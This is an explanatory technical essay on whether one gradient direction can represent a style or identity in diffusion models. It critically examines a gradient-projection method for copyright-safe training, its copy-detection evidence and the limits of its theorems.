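# Can a single gradient direction capture a style or an identity in a diffusion model?

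## What it means for an attribute to be one direction

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture matching a written prompt. Developers train such models on very large collections of captioned images, which include paintings by living artists, cartoon characters that studios own and photographs of real people. A *protected concept* is a style, a character or a person's likeness that a developer wants a model not to learn, or not to produce.

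Removing every training image that shows a concept also removes whatever else the model could learn from those images. A less wasteful approach is to treat the concept as a *direction*, a single vector in one of the model's numerical spaces, and subtract it. *Beyond Memorization* (Kothandaraman and Pytlarz, 2025) applies this idea in its simplest form by computing one gradient from one description of the concept and removing it from the training updates. Whether this can work depends on the shape a style or an identity has inside the model, and on which of several meanings of "direction" is intended.

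### How the model learns, and how a prompt steers it

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image $x_0$, pick a noise level $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

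The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ is nearly the clean image and $x_T$ is nearly pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$, which are the same for all thousand noise levels, to shrink the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise and runs the network from $t = T$ down to 1, removing a little of the predicted noise each time.

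Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this process from pixels to a compressed version of the image, the latent $z$, and gave the network a prompt to work with. A text encoder $\tau$ turns the prompt $y$ into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). This list is the prompt embedding. Cross-attention layers then feed the token vectors into the image at each location, in proportions that depend on what is already there. The training loss becomes

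$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y))\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over captioned images, draws of noise and noise levels. Many newer models predict a velocity (the clean image minus the noise) in place of the noise. The loss in *PiD* (2026) is of this kind, and it is still a squared error with the prompt as an input, so the talk of gradients below applies to it unchanged.

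At generation time, many systems amplify the prompt with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At every step the network makes one prediction with the prompt embedding $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$ greater than 1:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

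*Generative Models* (2026) reports that stronger guidance improves the match to the prompt but reduces variety. The term in brackets is already a kind of direction, and every prompt has one, but the network recomputes it for each image at each step. The claim that an attribute *is* one direction is much stronger, because it requires a single fixed vector to work for every image and step.

### Three spaces in which to look

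People have looked for such vectors in three places.

A direction can be defined in a model's weights, which are a long list of numbers, as a pattern of changes to that list. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one base model about 65,000 times, each time on pictures of a different synthetic person, and treated each resulting model as a point in weight space. To make this practical, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a layer's weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it, $BA$. $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, and the dimension they share, the rank, limits how many independent patterns the addition can hold. Even at rank 1, the additions came to 100,000 numbers per person, because every edited layer gets its own. "Rank one" and "one direction" are easy to confuse, but rank describes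 a single layer's matrix, while a direction in weight space covers all the edited layers at once.

Another method changes the prompt embedding and leaves the model's weights alone. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (Baumann, Krause and colleagues, 2024) gets an age direction by subtracting the vector for "person" in "a young person" from the vector for "person" in "an old person". Adding a multiple of this direction to a noun's vector in a new prompt makes that subject older or younger, and the size of the multiple controls by how much.

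The last place is the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes while it works on a particular image. A U-Net shrinks the image to a small grid and then enlarges it again, and much of the early work used the activations at the smallest grid, called the bottleneck. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) produced a smile by adding one difference vector there. The vector was long because the researchers had concatenated the bottleneck activations from all the noise levels. They also noted that these activations determine most, but not all, of an image's high-level content.

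"One direction" may mean one for the whole model or one for each layer and noise level, which is a large difference. *SCALEX* (2025) describes bottleneck activations as highly dependent on the noise level, with early steps influencing coarse attributes and late steps fine detail. But in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), replacing the separate direction for each step with their average gave almost the same edit, though the evidence is a pair of edited photographs of faces. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a similar result across images. Each direction strictly belongs to one noisy sample, but the directions overlap enough that their average can be used on any sample. Both results concern increasing or decreasing an attribute, and they don't show whether the average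 direction captures everything the separate ones did.

A finding in one space does not automatically apply in another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show this mathematically in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. The entries of two vectors from different layers do not refer to the same things, even if the vectors have the same number of entries, so comparing them requires an explicit map between the layers. Even within one space, adding a vector depends on its length, whereas removing it depends only on the line it lies on. Their example is an earlier study of refusals in language models, which used the same array of numbers for both operations and counted both results as evidence for a single refusal direction.

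In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) moved in a straight line through prompt-embedding space from "Person" to "Old person", kept the noise fixed, and passed the resulting images through CLIP, a separate model that places images and texts in a shared space. The path through CLIP's space was far from straight. Over 700 such paths between various concepts, the distance from start to end averaged 17 percent of the distance travelled. It is less clear how much of this is curvature, because consecutive steps had an average cosine of −0.47, meaning that they pointed partly backwards, and random jitter around a fixed point would give about −0.5. The result is good evidence that straight lines in one space do not stay straight in another, but weaker evidence that they become smooth curves.

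### Gradients, subspaces and projecting out

The *parameter gradient* $\nabla_\theta L$ is the vector that lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training takes small steps against it. The *embedding gradient* $\nabla_c L$ does the same for the numbers in the prompt embedding while the weights stay fixed. One image and one loss therefore yield two gradients in different spaces. Both gradients change somewhat each time they are computed, even for the same description, because the loss is an average over noise levels and noise draws, and a training step samples only a few of them.

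*Projecting out* a direction $g$ from a vector $v$ means subtracting the part of $v$ that lies along $g$:

$$v_\perp = v - \frac{\langle v, g\rangle}{\|g\|^2}\, g$$

The inner product $\langle v, g\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If $v = (3, 4)$ and $g = (0, 2)$, then $v_\perp = (3, 0)$, and making $g$ ten times longer would not change $v_\perp$. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz use this formula with $v$ as the ordinary training gradient and $g$ as the gradient for the forbidden description, and they add a factor that sets how much of the overlap to subtract.

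A *subspace* is the set of all combinations of some directions, and its *dimension* is the number of independent directions in it. In a toy dataset from *ELROND*, squares vary only in color, which takes three numbers (red, green and blue), so the space of possible changes to a square has dimension three. Circles vary in color, size, and horizontal and vertical position, so that space has dimension six for a circle.

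To project out $k$ independent directions at once, stack them as the columns of a matrix $G$ and compute

$$v_\perp = v - G\,(G^\top G)^{-1} G^\top v$$

If the columns are perpendicular and have length one, this reduces to $v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle v, u_i\rangle u_i$, where $u_i$ is the $i$-th column. If the directions overlap, the matrix in the middle is needed. Applying the one-direction formula to each direction in turn fails because subtracting the second generally adds back a little of the first.

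How much a single projection can remove depends on the dimension of the subspace that an attribute's vectors occupy. If the vectors spread evenly over a subspace of dimension $k$, projecting out one direction in it removes on average $1/k$ of their squared length, which is all of it if $k$ is 1, half if $k$ is 2, and a tenth if $k$ is 10. If the vectors cluster around one direction, projecting out that direction removes a much larger share.

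### What shape might a style or an identity have?

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks store concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form (all the features a network uses are directions in its activations) from a weak form (some of them are). The strong form has known counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and numbers in a spiral. One recurrent network encodes the position of a token in concentric layers. The image-recognition model DINOv2 appears to distinguish handwritten digits by how close an activation lies to one of several centers. None of these networks generates images, so they show that other kinds of representation are possible, but not whether a diffusion model uses one for a style such as Van Gogh's.

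The weak form has the opposite problem. It is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore ask that any such claim name the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data. How the feature is described can matter a great deal. In a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but it could tell "my piece" from "your piece" with 99 percent. A poor description of a protected concept could likewise make a linear readout less accurate. Lee and colleagues also distinguish information that can be read off the activations from information that the network uses to produce its output.

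Methods that work on parameter gradients need a further assumption, because both forms of the hypothesis are about activations. Even if every artist's style were exactly one direction in some layer's activations, the gradients for that style, taken over many images and noise levels, might not all lie along one line in weight space.

An attribute that is not one direction could take several other forms. The closest to a single direction is a subspace of low dimension $k$, in which a painter's brushwork, palette and favorite motifs vary separately. Projecting out one direction would then remove part of the style, and projecting out $k$ directions could remove all of it.

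An attribute could also be a set of separate clusters. A broad category such as violence covers a fistfight, a battlefield and a bloodstained floor, which may have little in common inside the model. A direction computed from an example of a fistfight may have little effect on the others.

A curved surface is harder to handle because the right direction changes as you move along it. Baumann and colleagues saw signs of this in prompt-embedding space. Small moves changed the image smoothly, but larger ones produced "phase changes", where the image changed substantially within a short stretch of the path. They concluded that the space is smooth locally but not globally.

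These shapes can coexist in one network. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write an activation as a sum of a few straight pieces and a few curved ones:

$$h = \sum_j a_j c_j + \sum_r p_r$$

where each $c_j$ is a fixed direction with a positive strength $a_j$, and each $p_r$ is a point on some multidimensional, possibly curved, shape. They trained a tiny network to do two jobs at once, addition modulo 53 and the reproduction of a short list of numbers. The addition lived on two circles that together took up four dimensions, and the list took up eight. With projections that followed the local geometry, and so differed from one activation to the next, the researchers could badly damage either ability while leaving the other almost intact.

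Finally, an attribute may be a pattern spread over many layers. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz themselves argue that pruning fails as a defense because "memorized concepts are distributed across the network". Such a pattern could still be a single direction in weight space, because a parameter gradient has entries in every layer that training can change. It would, however, be evidence against finding the whole concept in the activations of one layer.

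### Sufficient, complete and pure

Suppose someone has found a "Van Gogh direction". There are three quite different things one might want to know about it.

A direction is *sufficient* for a style if moving along it makes the style appear, grow or shrink. With the prompt "a harbor at dusk", for example, adding a Van Gogh vector fills the water with thick swirling strokes. The direction is *complete* if removing it removes all of the style. A direction that captured the swirls of the late paintings but not the dark browns of *The Potato Eaters* would be incomplete, because a user could still get a recognizable Van Gogh after the removal. The direction is *pure* if it carries only that style. If removing it also removes sunflowers or Gauguin's style, it is not pure.

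A direction can have any one of these properties without the others. If Van Gogh's style spans two directions, brushwork and palette, the brushwork direction alone can evoke him convincingly, but removing it leaves the palette intact. A direction that mixes brushwork with sunflowers may evoke him just as well, even though sunflowers are not part of the style. A direction for painting in general might be complete, because removing it removes all of Van Gogh's style, but it would be very impure, because other painting styles would go too. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that removing the same direction would remove the style. A developer who wants to block a concept needs a complete direction, and it must also be pure if the model is to keep learning from the rest of the image.

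A person's identity differs in kind from an attribute such as age, which is a scale on which everyone has a place and can be moved. In the weight space that Dravid and colleagues built, adding a beard is a direction, while a person is a point, which they described with 1,000 coordinates when they searched for such directions. They also reconstructed people from a single photograph, representing each person as a new model at a point in a subspace built from the main patterns of variation among the existing models. A face-recognition network gave these reconstructions an average similarity score of 0.64, close to the 0.69 that ordinary fine-tuning reached with several photographs and above the 0.43 it reached with one. The method still struggled with people whose features were rare among the training models.

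We can always define a person's direction as the vector from the average person to that person. This direction is sufficient in a trivial sense, since following it to the end produces the right face. But it also includes the person's age, sex and hair color, which millions of other people share, so projecting it out would disturb all of these. An artist's style seems to fall between an attribute like age and an identity. It comes in degrees, as age does, but it is also a particular combination of habits, many of which other painters share.

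## Training a model with one forbidden gradient direction

Kothandaraman and Pytlarz, of Dolby Laboratories, want to let developers train a model on a picture of a protected character and have it learn everything from the picture except the character, which they call selective learning. They define the "forbidden subspace" of a concept as all the multiples of a single parameter gradient. The subspace therefore has dimension one by definition, and they do not investigate what shape the concept has.

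### One update, step by step

The worked example is the hero of the animated film *Kung Fu Panda*. One picture of the character comes with two captions. The model may learn what the main prompt describes, "a panda doing kung fu", but not what the forbidden prompt describes: a huge panda with small ears, bandaged ankles, distinct fur patterns, and yellow shorts with a red and yellow waistband.

Each update begins with the ordinary training loss for the picture and the main prompt, which gives the gradient $g_{\text{main}}$. The same picture and the same weights, now with the forbidden prompt, give a second gradient, $g_{\text{feat}}$. The method then subtracts some of the overlap:

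$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{main}} - \lambda\,c\,g_{\text{feat}}, \qquad c = \langle g_{\text{feat}}, g_{\text{main}}\rangle \,/\, \|g_{\text{feat}}\|^2$$

At a strength of $\lambda = 1$, this is the full projection. Because the subtraction shortens the gradient, the method stretches the result back to the length of $g_{\text{main}}$, and only then changes the weights, with $\eta$ as the step size:

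$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\|g_{\text{main}}\|}{\|g_{\text{proj}}\|}\; g_{\text{proj}}$$

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model reproduced the film character down to the ears and the waistband. With projection, it drew a generic panda doing kung fu, as it had before any fine-tuning.

The method recomputes the forbidden direction from the current weights at every update, so a run of 8,000 updates subtracts along up to 8,000 different vectors, one per update. Success would therefore support the claim that one gradient is a good enough stand-in for the concept at any given point in training, which is weaker than the claim that a single fixed vector holds the concept.

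Second, both gradients come from the whole picture. The loss adds up errors everywhere in the image, so moving the weights along $g_{\text{feat}}$ would make the model worse at denoising the entire picture under the forbidden prompt, and moving them the opposite way would make it better. The caption influences this direction but does not limit it to the part of the picture that the caption describes. Even if the forbidden prompt mentioned only yellow shorts, the background would still contribute to the gradient.

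### A strength of 0.1 instead of 1

The paper's mathematical guarantees assume $\lambda = 1$, but Kothandaraman and Pytlarz found that this value made training unstable, so they used 0.1. They describe this as a tension between theoretical completeness and empirical stability, but a small example suggests that the gap between theory and practice is wider than that description implies.

In the earlier projection example, $g_{\text{main}} = (3, 4)$ and $g_{\text{feat}} = (0, 2)$, so the forbidden part of the main gradient is the 4. Full projection leaves $(3, 0)$, which becomes $(5, 0)$ after rescaling. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the subtraction leaves $(3, 3.6)$, which becomes about $(3.2, 3.84)$ after rescaling. Because rescaling restores some of what the subtraction removed, the forbidden part shrinks by only 4 percent, from 4 to 3.84.

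The cut cannot exceed 10 percent, and it approaches that limit only when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, in which case there is little to remove. When they overlap heavily, the cut is much smaller, about 1 percent at a cosine of 0.95. Heavy overlap seems quite likely here because both gradients come from the same picture, but Kothandaraman and Pytlarz do not report the cosine.

Rescaling may also have contributed to the failure at $\lambda = 1$. If the two gradients have a cosine of 0.99, full projection leaves only 14 percent of the original length, and the method then multiplies that remainder, including any random noise in it, by seven. This is a guess from the formula, which a run at $\lambda = 1$ without rescaling would test.

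### Two stages, two captions

Kothandaraman and Pytlarz recommend training in two stages, because an untrained network cannot tell one object from another and its gradient for a forbidden prompt would mean very little. The developer first splits the data into sensitive and non-sensitive images and trains on the non-sensitive ones in the usual way. The developer then fine-tunes on the sensitive images, with projection switched on only for those images.

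The first stage of this protocol keeps pictures of the protected character away from the model, but the second stage needs that same model to produce a useful gradient for the character. The solution is to describe the character in words the model already knows, such as "panda" and "shorts". This is plausible for a cartoon costume but much less so for a real person's face, because two people can fit the same description of hair, nose and chin without looking alike.

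Kothandaraman and Pytlarz started from an existing model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, rather than carrying out the first stage themselves, and fine-tuned it by adding LoRA layers. Their experiments therefore test what fine-tuning adds to a model already trained on many pictures. They don't show whether a developer could keep a concept out of a model from the start.

A language model, GPT-OSS 20B, writes two prompts for every image because writing them by hand would take too long. It receives the original caption with instructions to identify whatever would be copyright-sensitive in the picture. It then writes one prompt without those things and another with only those things, each at most 77 tokens long. Because the language model works from the caption, it cannot forbid anything the caption leaves out.

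The paper's example pair of prompts shows how roughly this can work. The main prompt describes a cartoon-style interior with a wooden floor, a tall bookshelf, a wooden table with a teapot, a striped chair and a large golden vase. The forbidden prompt starts as it should, with a purple animated character who wears a white hat and a blue scarf and holds a sword, but it then includes the same floor, bookshelf, table with a teapot, chair and vase. Both prompts also describe the style, with "cartoon-style" and "colorful palette" in the main prompt and "cartoonish colorful style" in the forbidden one.

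The instruction had asked for sensitive entities only, and a teapot is not one. With these prompts, the method subtracts part of the training signal for furniture that the model is supposed to learn from the main prompt. It is also hard to say what the forbidden direction represents. It is closer to "this room with this character in it" than to the character alone, so its purity is already doubtful.

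### Five tests

The training images came from OpenVid, a large collection of captioned videos. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz chose videos whose captions contained the word "animated" or "person", neither of which is specific to an artist's style. They took the middle frame of each video and selected 2,413 images that they describe as highly memorized and copyrighted.

The first test compared fine-tuning with and without projection on each of 80 pictures separately, for 8,000 steps per run. The other four tests used training sets of many pictures. All runs in those four tests, with or without projection, also used two existing safeguards against memorization, one applied to the data and one to the model, so the comparison shows what projection adds to those safeguards.

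The main measure is self-supervised copy detection (SSCD). A score near 1 means the generated image is a copy of the training image, and lower scores mean less copying. The researchers ran these tests with the same main prompts they had used in training.

| Test | Training images | Trainable parameters | SSCD without projection | SSCD with projection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per run, 80 runs | 1.7 million | 0.7298 | 0.6656 | 9% |
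| 2 | 80 | 1.7 million | 0.3431 | 0.3315 | 3% |
| 3 | 80 | 54.4 million | 0.6054 | 0.4970 | 18% |
| 4 | 395 | 54.4 million | 0.5918 | 0.3091 | 48% |
| 5 | 2,413 | 108.8 million | 0.6205 | 0.2241 | 64% |

The first version of the paper reported scores of 0.4648 and 0.2454 for the 395 images, and a revision replaced these with the higher pair. Projection also lowered the scores when the researchers searched for prompt embeddings that would make the model reproduce a training image.

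All five differences go the same way, and the last two are large. The second is so small that only repeated runs could show whether it is real. The first test is the most direct test of whether one direction can capture one concept, because each run has a single picture and a single forbidden prompt. In that test, projection removed only a small part of the copying.

The benefit may grow with the number of images partly because each image is repeated less often. If a model trains on the same picture at every step, slowing its progress along the forbidden direction by a few percent only delays the outcome. With thousands of pictures, it may train on each one too few times to make up the delay. But model size also changed between the fourth and fifth tests, so the table cannot separate its effect from that of the number of images.

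A 64 percent drop in the score is also hard to explain when the method removes at most 10 percent of the forbidden part of each update. Small differences can compound over thousands of updates, since each update changes the starting point for the next. If that happened, the drop results from the whole course of training and does not measure how much of the concept lay along the forbidden direction.

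Using CLIP similarity scores, Kothandaraman and Pytlarz found that the model continued to follow its prompts. The score changed by less than half a point in the first three tests, for example from 30.18 to 30.10 in the single-image runs, and rose from 31.49 to 33.22 in the largest test. The scores compare images with the main prompt, so a high score means that the requested scene is present but doesn't show whether the protected character is also present.

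The price is training time, which nearly doubles because every sensitive image needs a second forward and backward pass.

CVF's proceedings page for *Authenticity & Provenance in the age of Generative AI* (2026), a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, lists the paper with the subtitle *Selective Learning for Copyright-Safe Diffusion Model Training*. The supplement to this version has the same projection formula and the same pair of example prompts. It adds the kernel inception distance, a measure of image quality that compares the generated images as a group with the training frames. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz treat values below 0.01 as a close match and slightly negative values, such as −0.005, as equivalent to zero. The supplement also states the theory more carefully, specifying that exact orthogonality requires $\lambda = 1$.

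### What a copy-detection score can detect

The evidence that projection blocks protected concepts rests mostly on SSCD, which was designed to detect copied images, not to recognize concepts. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues built it at Meta (*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, 2022) to help online platforms recognize new uploads of images that moderators had already judged. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, typically 512, and the score is the cosine between the two lists.

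Pizzi and colleagues made altered versions of each image, using changes that included cropping, heavy blur, conversion to grayscale and shifts in color. They trained the network to produce similar lists of numbers for versions of the same image and dissimilar lists for different images. A network trained this way learns to ignore palette and fine texture, which are much of what people mean by a painter's style.

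The copy detector also learns to separate different pictures of the same subject. Pizzi and colleagues write that an ideal copy detector would place even semantically similar images far from each other. Two unrelated stills of the kung fu panda, one leaping and one eating noodles, should therefore get a low score. A fall from 0.62 to 0.22 is good evidence that the model stopped reproducing particular frames, but the model could still have learned the character perfectly and drawn it in a new pose.

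Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, tested how well SSCD recognizes style by checking how often the nearest match to a painting was by the same artist, using about 80,000 works by 1,119 artists. The match was correct 36 percent of the time with SSCD, 59 percent with CLIP, and 65 percent with a network they had trained specifically on style. Guessing would succeed about once in a thousand tries, so SSCD does pick up something correlated with style, perhaps the subjects an artist preferred. In a smaller test, thirty people without art training chose which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given one. SSCD was the only automatic method that did worse than they did.

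A measure designed for style can find things that SSCD would probably miss. Somepalli and colleagues used theirs to compare the output of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the typical work of 96 artists. The illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low, and the researchers learned only afterwards that the model's developers had reportedly left his work out of the training data. The measure is far from perfect and confuses Monet with Sisley, for example, but testing the models from Dolby with it would reveal much more about style than the SSCD scores do.

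Kothandaraman and Pytlarz note that their method's outputs keep the composition and "stylistic cues" of the training frames. They count this as an advantage because it shows that the model is still learning from the pictures, and they do not present the method as a way to remove style. The experiments therefore offer no evidence that it would protect an artist who objects to a model imitating their way of painting.

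Another reason SSCD has trouble with characters is that a character usually fills only part of a frame. Pizzi and colleagues warn that copies of a small region are hard to detect with a single list of numbers for the whole image. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) tests this directly by pasting patches from one image into another so that the two share all, half, a quarter or none of their content. SSCD's scores varied widely when the images shared half or a quarter. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) likewise finds that SSCD can miss fine differences in layout or style. If a model redrew the background but copied the protected panda exactly, the score could still fall a long way.

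The scores are hard to interpret even as a measure of copying, because a model generates a different image each time it starts from new noise. *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the average score, the 95th percentile and the share of images above 0.5, a common cutoff for calling an image a copy. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz give one number for each condition and do not explain how they combined the individual scores.

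A low typical score can hide occasional copies. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) describes nine training images for which the outputs of an older Stable Diffusion model had a median score of 0.122. Yet about 7 percent of the outputs scored above 0.5, and the model did occasionally copy most of the nine images. A model that scores 0.2241 may therefore never copy, or may copy occasionally. The 0.5 cutoff is also a convention, which *The Null Is the Hard Part* criticizes as uncalibrated. The single-image runs remain above it even with projection, at 0.6656.

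### One direction against none

All five tests compare training with one forbidden direction to training with none. Because none of them tries several directions, they cannot show whether a single gradient captures a whole concept or only enough of it to disrupt the copying of a picture. A further test could use five different descriptions of the same character, compute a gradient from each, and project out all five together. If the character appeared just as rarely with one direction projected out as with five, that would give some support to the assumption that a single direction captures the concept.

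It is also unclear whether the forbidden prompt matters. Both gradients come from the same picture, so subtracting the gradient for an irrelevant or empty prompt might reduce copying nearly as much. The method would then work by making a particular picture harder to learn, whatever the prompt forbids.

Both experiments would need many pictures of one character, with some held back for testing. The existing tests instead give every picture its own forbidden prompt and score each output against its own training frame. Training would also be slow, because each additional forbidden gradient needs its own forward and backward pass. A run with five would take nearly six times as long as ordinary training.

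## What projecting out one gradient guarantees

Kothandaraman and Pytlarz describe the theorems behind their method as formal security guarantees. The theorems assume full projection ($\lambda = 1$) and concern a single update. The proofs are correct within those limits, but extending them from one update and one prompt to a whole concept requires several more assumptions and depends mostly on one of them.

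### Three theorems

Write $L_{\text{feat}}$ for the loss on the training picture with the forbidden prompt. The main theorem is that an update leaves $L_{\text{feat}}$ unchanged to first order, meaning that any change shrinks faster than the step size $\eta$. Full projection subtracts $c\,g_{\text{feat}}$ from $g_{\text{main}}$, with the number $c$ chosen so that $\langle g_{\text{main}}, g_{\text{feat}}\rangle = c\,\|g_{\text{feat}}\|^2$. The proof then takes two lines:

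$$\langle g_{\text{proj}}, g_{\text{feat}}\rangle = c\,\|g_{\text{feat}}\|^2 - c\,\|g_{\text{feat}}\|^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{feat}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{proj}}) = L_{\text{feat}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_{\text{feat}}, g_{\text{proj}}\rangle + O(\eta^2) = L_{\text{feat}}(\theta) + O(\eta^2)$$

Stretching $g_{\text{proj}}$ back to its old length does no harm here, because a multiple of a perpendicular vector is still perpendicular.

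The other two results follow from the same geometry. Let $P$ be the projection onto the line through $g_{\text{feat}}$. An update perpendicular to that line cannot change the weights' position along it, so $P\theta_{t+1} = P\theta_t$. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz define the "memorization capacity" of a feature as $M_f(\theta) = \|P\theta\|^2$ and conclude that it cannot grow.

$M_f$ probably does not measure memorization. Moving along $g_{\text{feat}}$ and moving against it have opposite effects on the model, but squaring erases the difference. If the component along $g_{\text{feat}}$ rises from 5 to 6, $M_f$ grows from 25 to 36 even though the model has become worse at drawing the character. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz justify the definition with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation, which treats the gradients of a network's outputs as constant during training. But under that approximation,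 what the model has learned depends on how far its weights have moved from their starting point, not on their distance from zero.

### From one prompt to a concept

The theorem covers only one of the many possible prompts for the kung fu panda. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz claim that any adversarial prompt for the forbidden feature will produce a gradient $g'_{\text{feat}}$ that lies in $S$, the span of $g_{\text{feat}}$, so the same projection removes it. Since $S$ has one dimension, every description of the character would have to give an exact multiple of $g_{\text{feat}}$. They offer no argument for this claim, and *Supplementary Material for Beyond Memorization* repeats it without proof.

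Taken literally, the claim also mixes up training and use. Someone who types a prompt into a finished model is not training it, so there is no gradient to project. A more charitable reading is that training never lowered the loss for that person's prompt. If $v$ is the gradient for the new prompt, the relevant quantity, before rescaling and with $c$ as above, is

$$\langle g_{\text{proj}}, v\rangle = \langle g_{\text{main}}, v\rangle - c\,\langle g_{\text{feat}}, v\rangle$$

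This is zero for every possible main gradient only if $v$ is a multiple of $g_{\text{feat}}$. If $v$ is perpendicular to $g_{\text{feat}}$, the second term is zero and the projection does not slow learning under the new prompt. How close real gradients are to parallel has to be measured.

### A constant loss with a changing picture

Even for the exact forbidden prompt, the model's predictions can change while the loss stays constant, because the loss is summed over the whole image. If the panda and the background each contribute 10 to the loss, an update that lowers the panda's contribution to 8 and raises the background's to 12 satisfies the theorem, even though it makes the model better at predicting the panda.

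*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the gradient of a loss from the gradients of the network's individual outputs. The loss gradient is a sum of the output gradients, weighted by the current errors, so projecting it out protects only that weighted sum. Keeping the predictions themselves fixed would require projecting out a gradient for every output number, and for an image those gradients span an enormous subspace.

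### The protected line moves

The forbidden gradient depends on the weights, the picture, the noise level, the noise draw and the wording of the prompt, and Kothandaraman and Pytlarz's method recomputes the forbidden subspace at every update. They argue that because every update satisfies the constraint, the final weights $\theta_T$ differ from the initial weights $\theta_0$ only in directions perpendicular to the forbidden subspace, but this would follow only if the subspace were fixed.

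In a model with two weights, if the forbidden gradient is $(1, 0)$, only the second weight may change. If the gradient has turned to $(0.8, 0.6)$ by the next update, the method permits a move along $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which changes the first weight. With LoRA, the gradient is almost certain to turn somewhat, because training usually starts with the matrix $B$ at zero. The gradient for the matrix $A$ is then zero at the first update and generally nonzero afterwards.

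Recomputing the gradient keeps the constraint accurate as the model changes. With infinitely small steps and gradients averaged over all noise levels, the forbidden loss would stay exactly constant throughout the run. Real steps are finite, so each can change the loss by an amount of order $\eta^2$. Halving the step size roughly quarters the error per step, but covering the same distance takes twice as many steps, so the total error roughly halves.

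Small steps do not fix the sampling problem. Projecting out a gradient computed at noise level 700 protects the loss at that level, but the loss at level 200 may still fall. If a concept influences composition at high noise and texture at low noise, the model could therefore still learn it when the gradient is computed at only one of those levels.

### The optimizer can undo the projection

The theorem assumes that the weights move along $g_{\text{proj}}$. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz write their update as plain gradient descent and do not name an optimizer. The choice matters because developers often fine-tune diffusion models with AdamW, which gives each weight its own step size. AdamW divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient.

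Suppose the forbidden gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the projected gradient is $(1, -2)$, which is perpendicular to it. AdamW's first step keeps little more than the signs of the projected gradient, so it subtracts a multiple of $(1, -1)$ from the weights. This vector's inner product with the forbidden gradient is 1, so the forbidden loss falls. Later steps also include momentum from earlier projected gradients, which were perpendicular to the forbidden directions at those steps. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, including their component along the forbidden direction.

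If the experiments used AdamW, the theorem would not have applied to them even at $\lambda = 1$. A simple fix is to project the step that the optimizer computes, just before changing the weights. Farajtabar and colleagues used plain gradient descent and left optimizers such as Adam for future work. *ONG* (2025) combines orthogonal projection with the natural gradient, which also rescales updates.

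### A worked example

Let the main gradient be $(3, 2, 2)$ and the forbidden gradient $(1, 0, 0)$. A reworded prompt for the same character gives the gradient $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the forbidden gradient. An update's progress on a prompt is its inner product with that prompt's gradient, which measures how fast the loss for that prompt falls.

| Update | Vector after rescaling | Progress on forbidden prompt | Progress on reworded prompt |
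|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (3, 2, 2) | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| Full projection | (0, 2.92, 2.92) | 0 | 2.33 |
| Projection with $\lambda = 0.1$ | (2.85, 2.11, 2.11) | 2.85 | 3.40 |

Full projection has exactly the effect the theorem guarantees for the forbidden prompt, but it leaves 69 percent of the original progress on the reworded prompt. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, 95 percent of the progress remains even on the forbidden prompt, and progress on the reworded prompt is almost unchanged.

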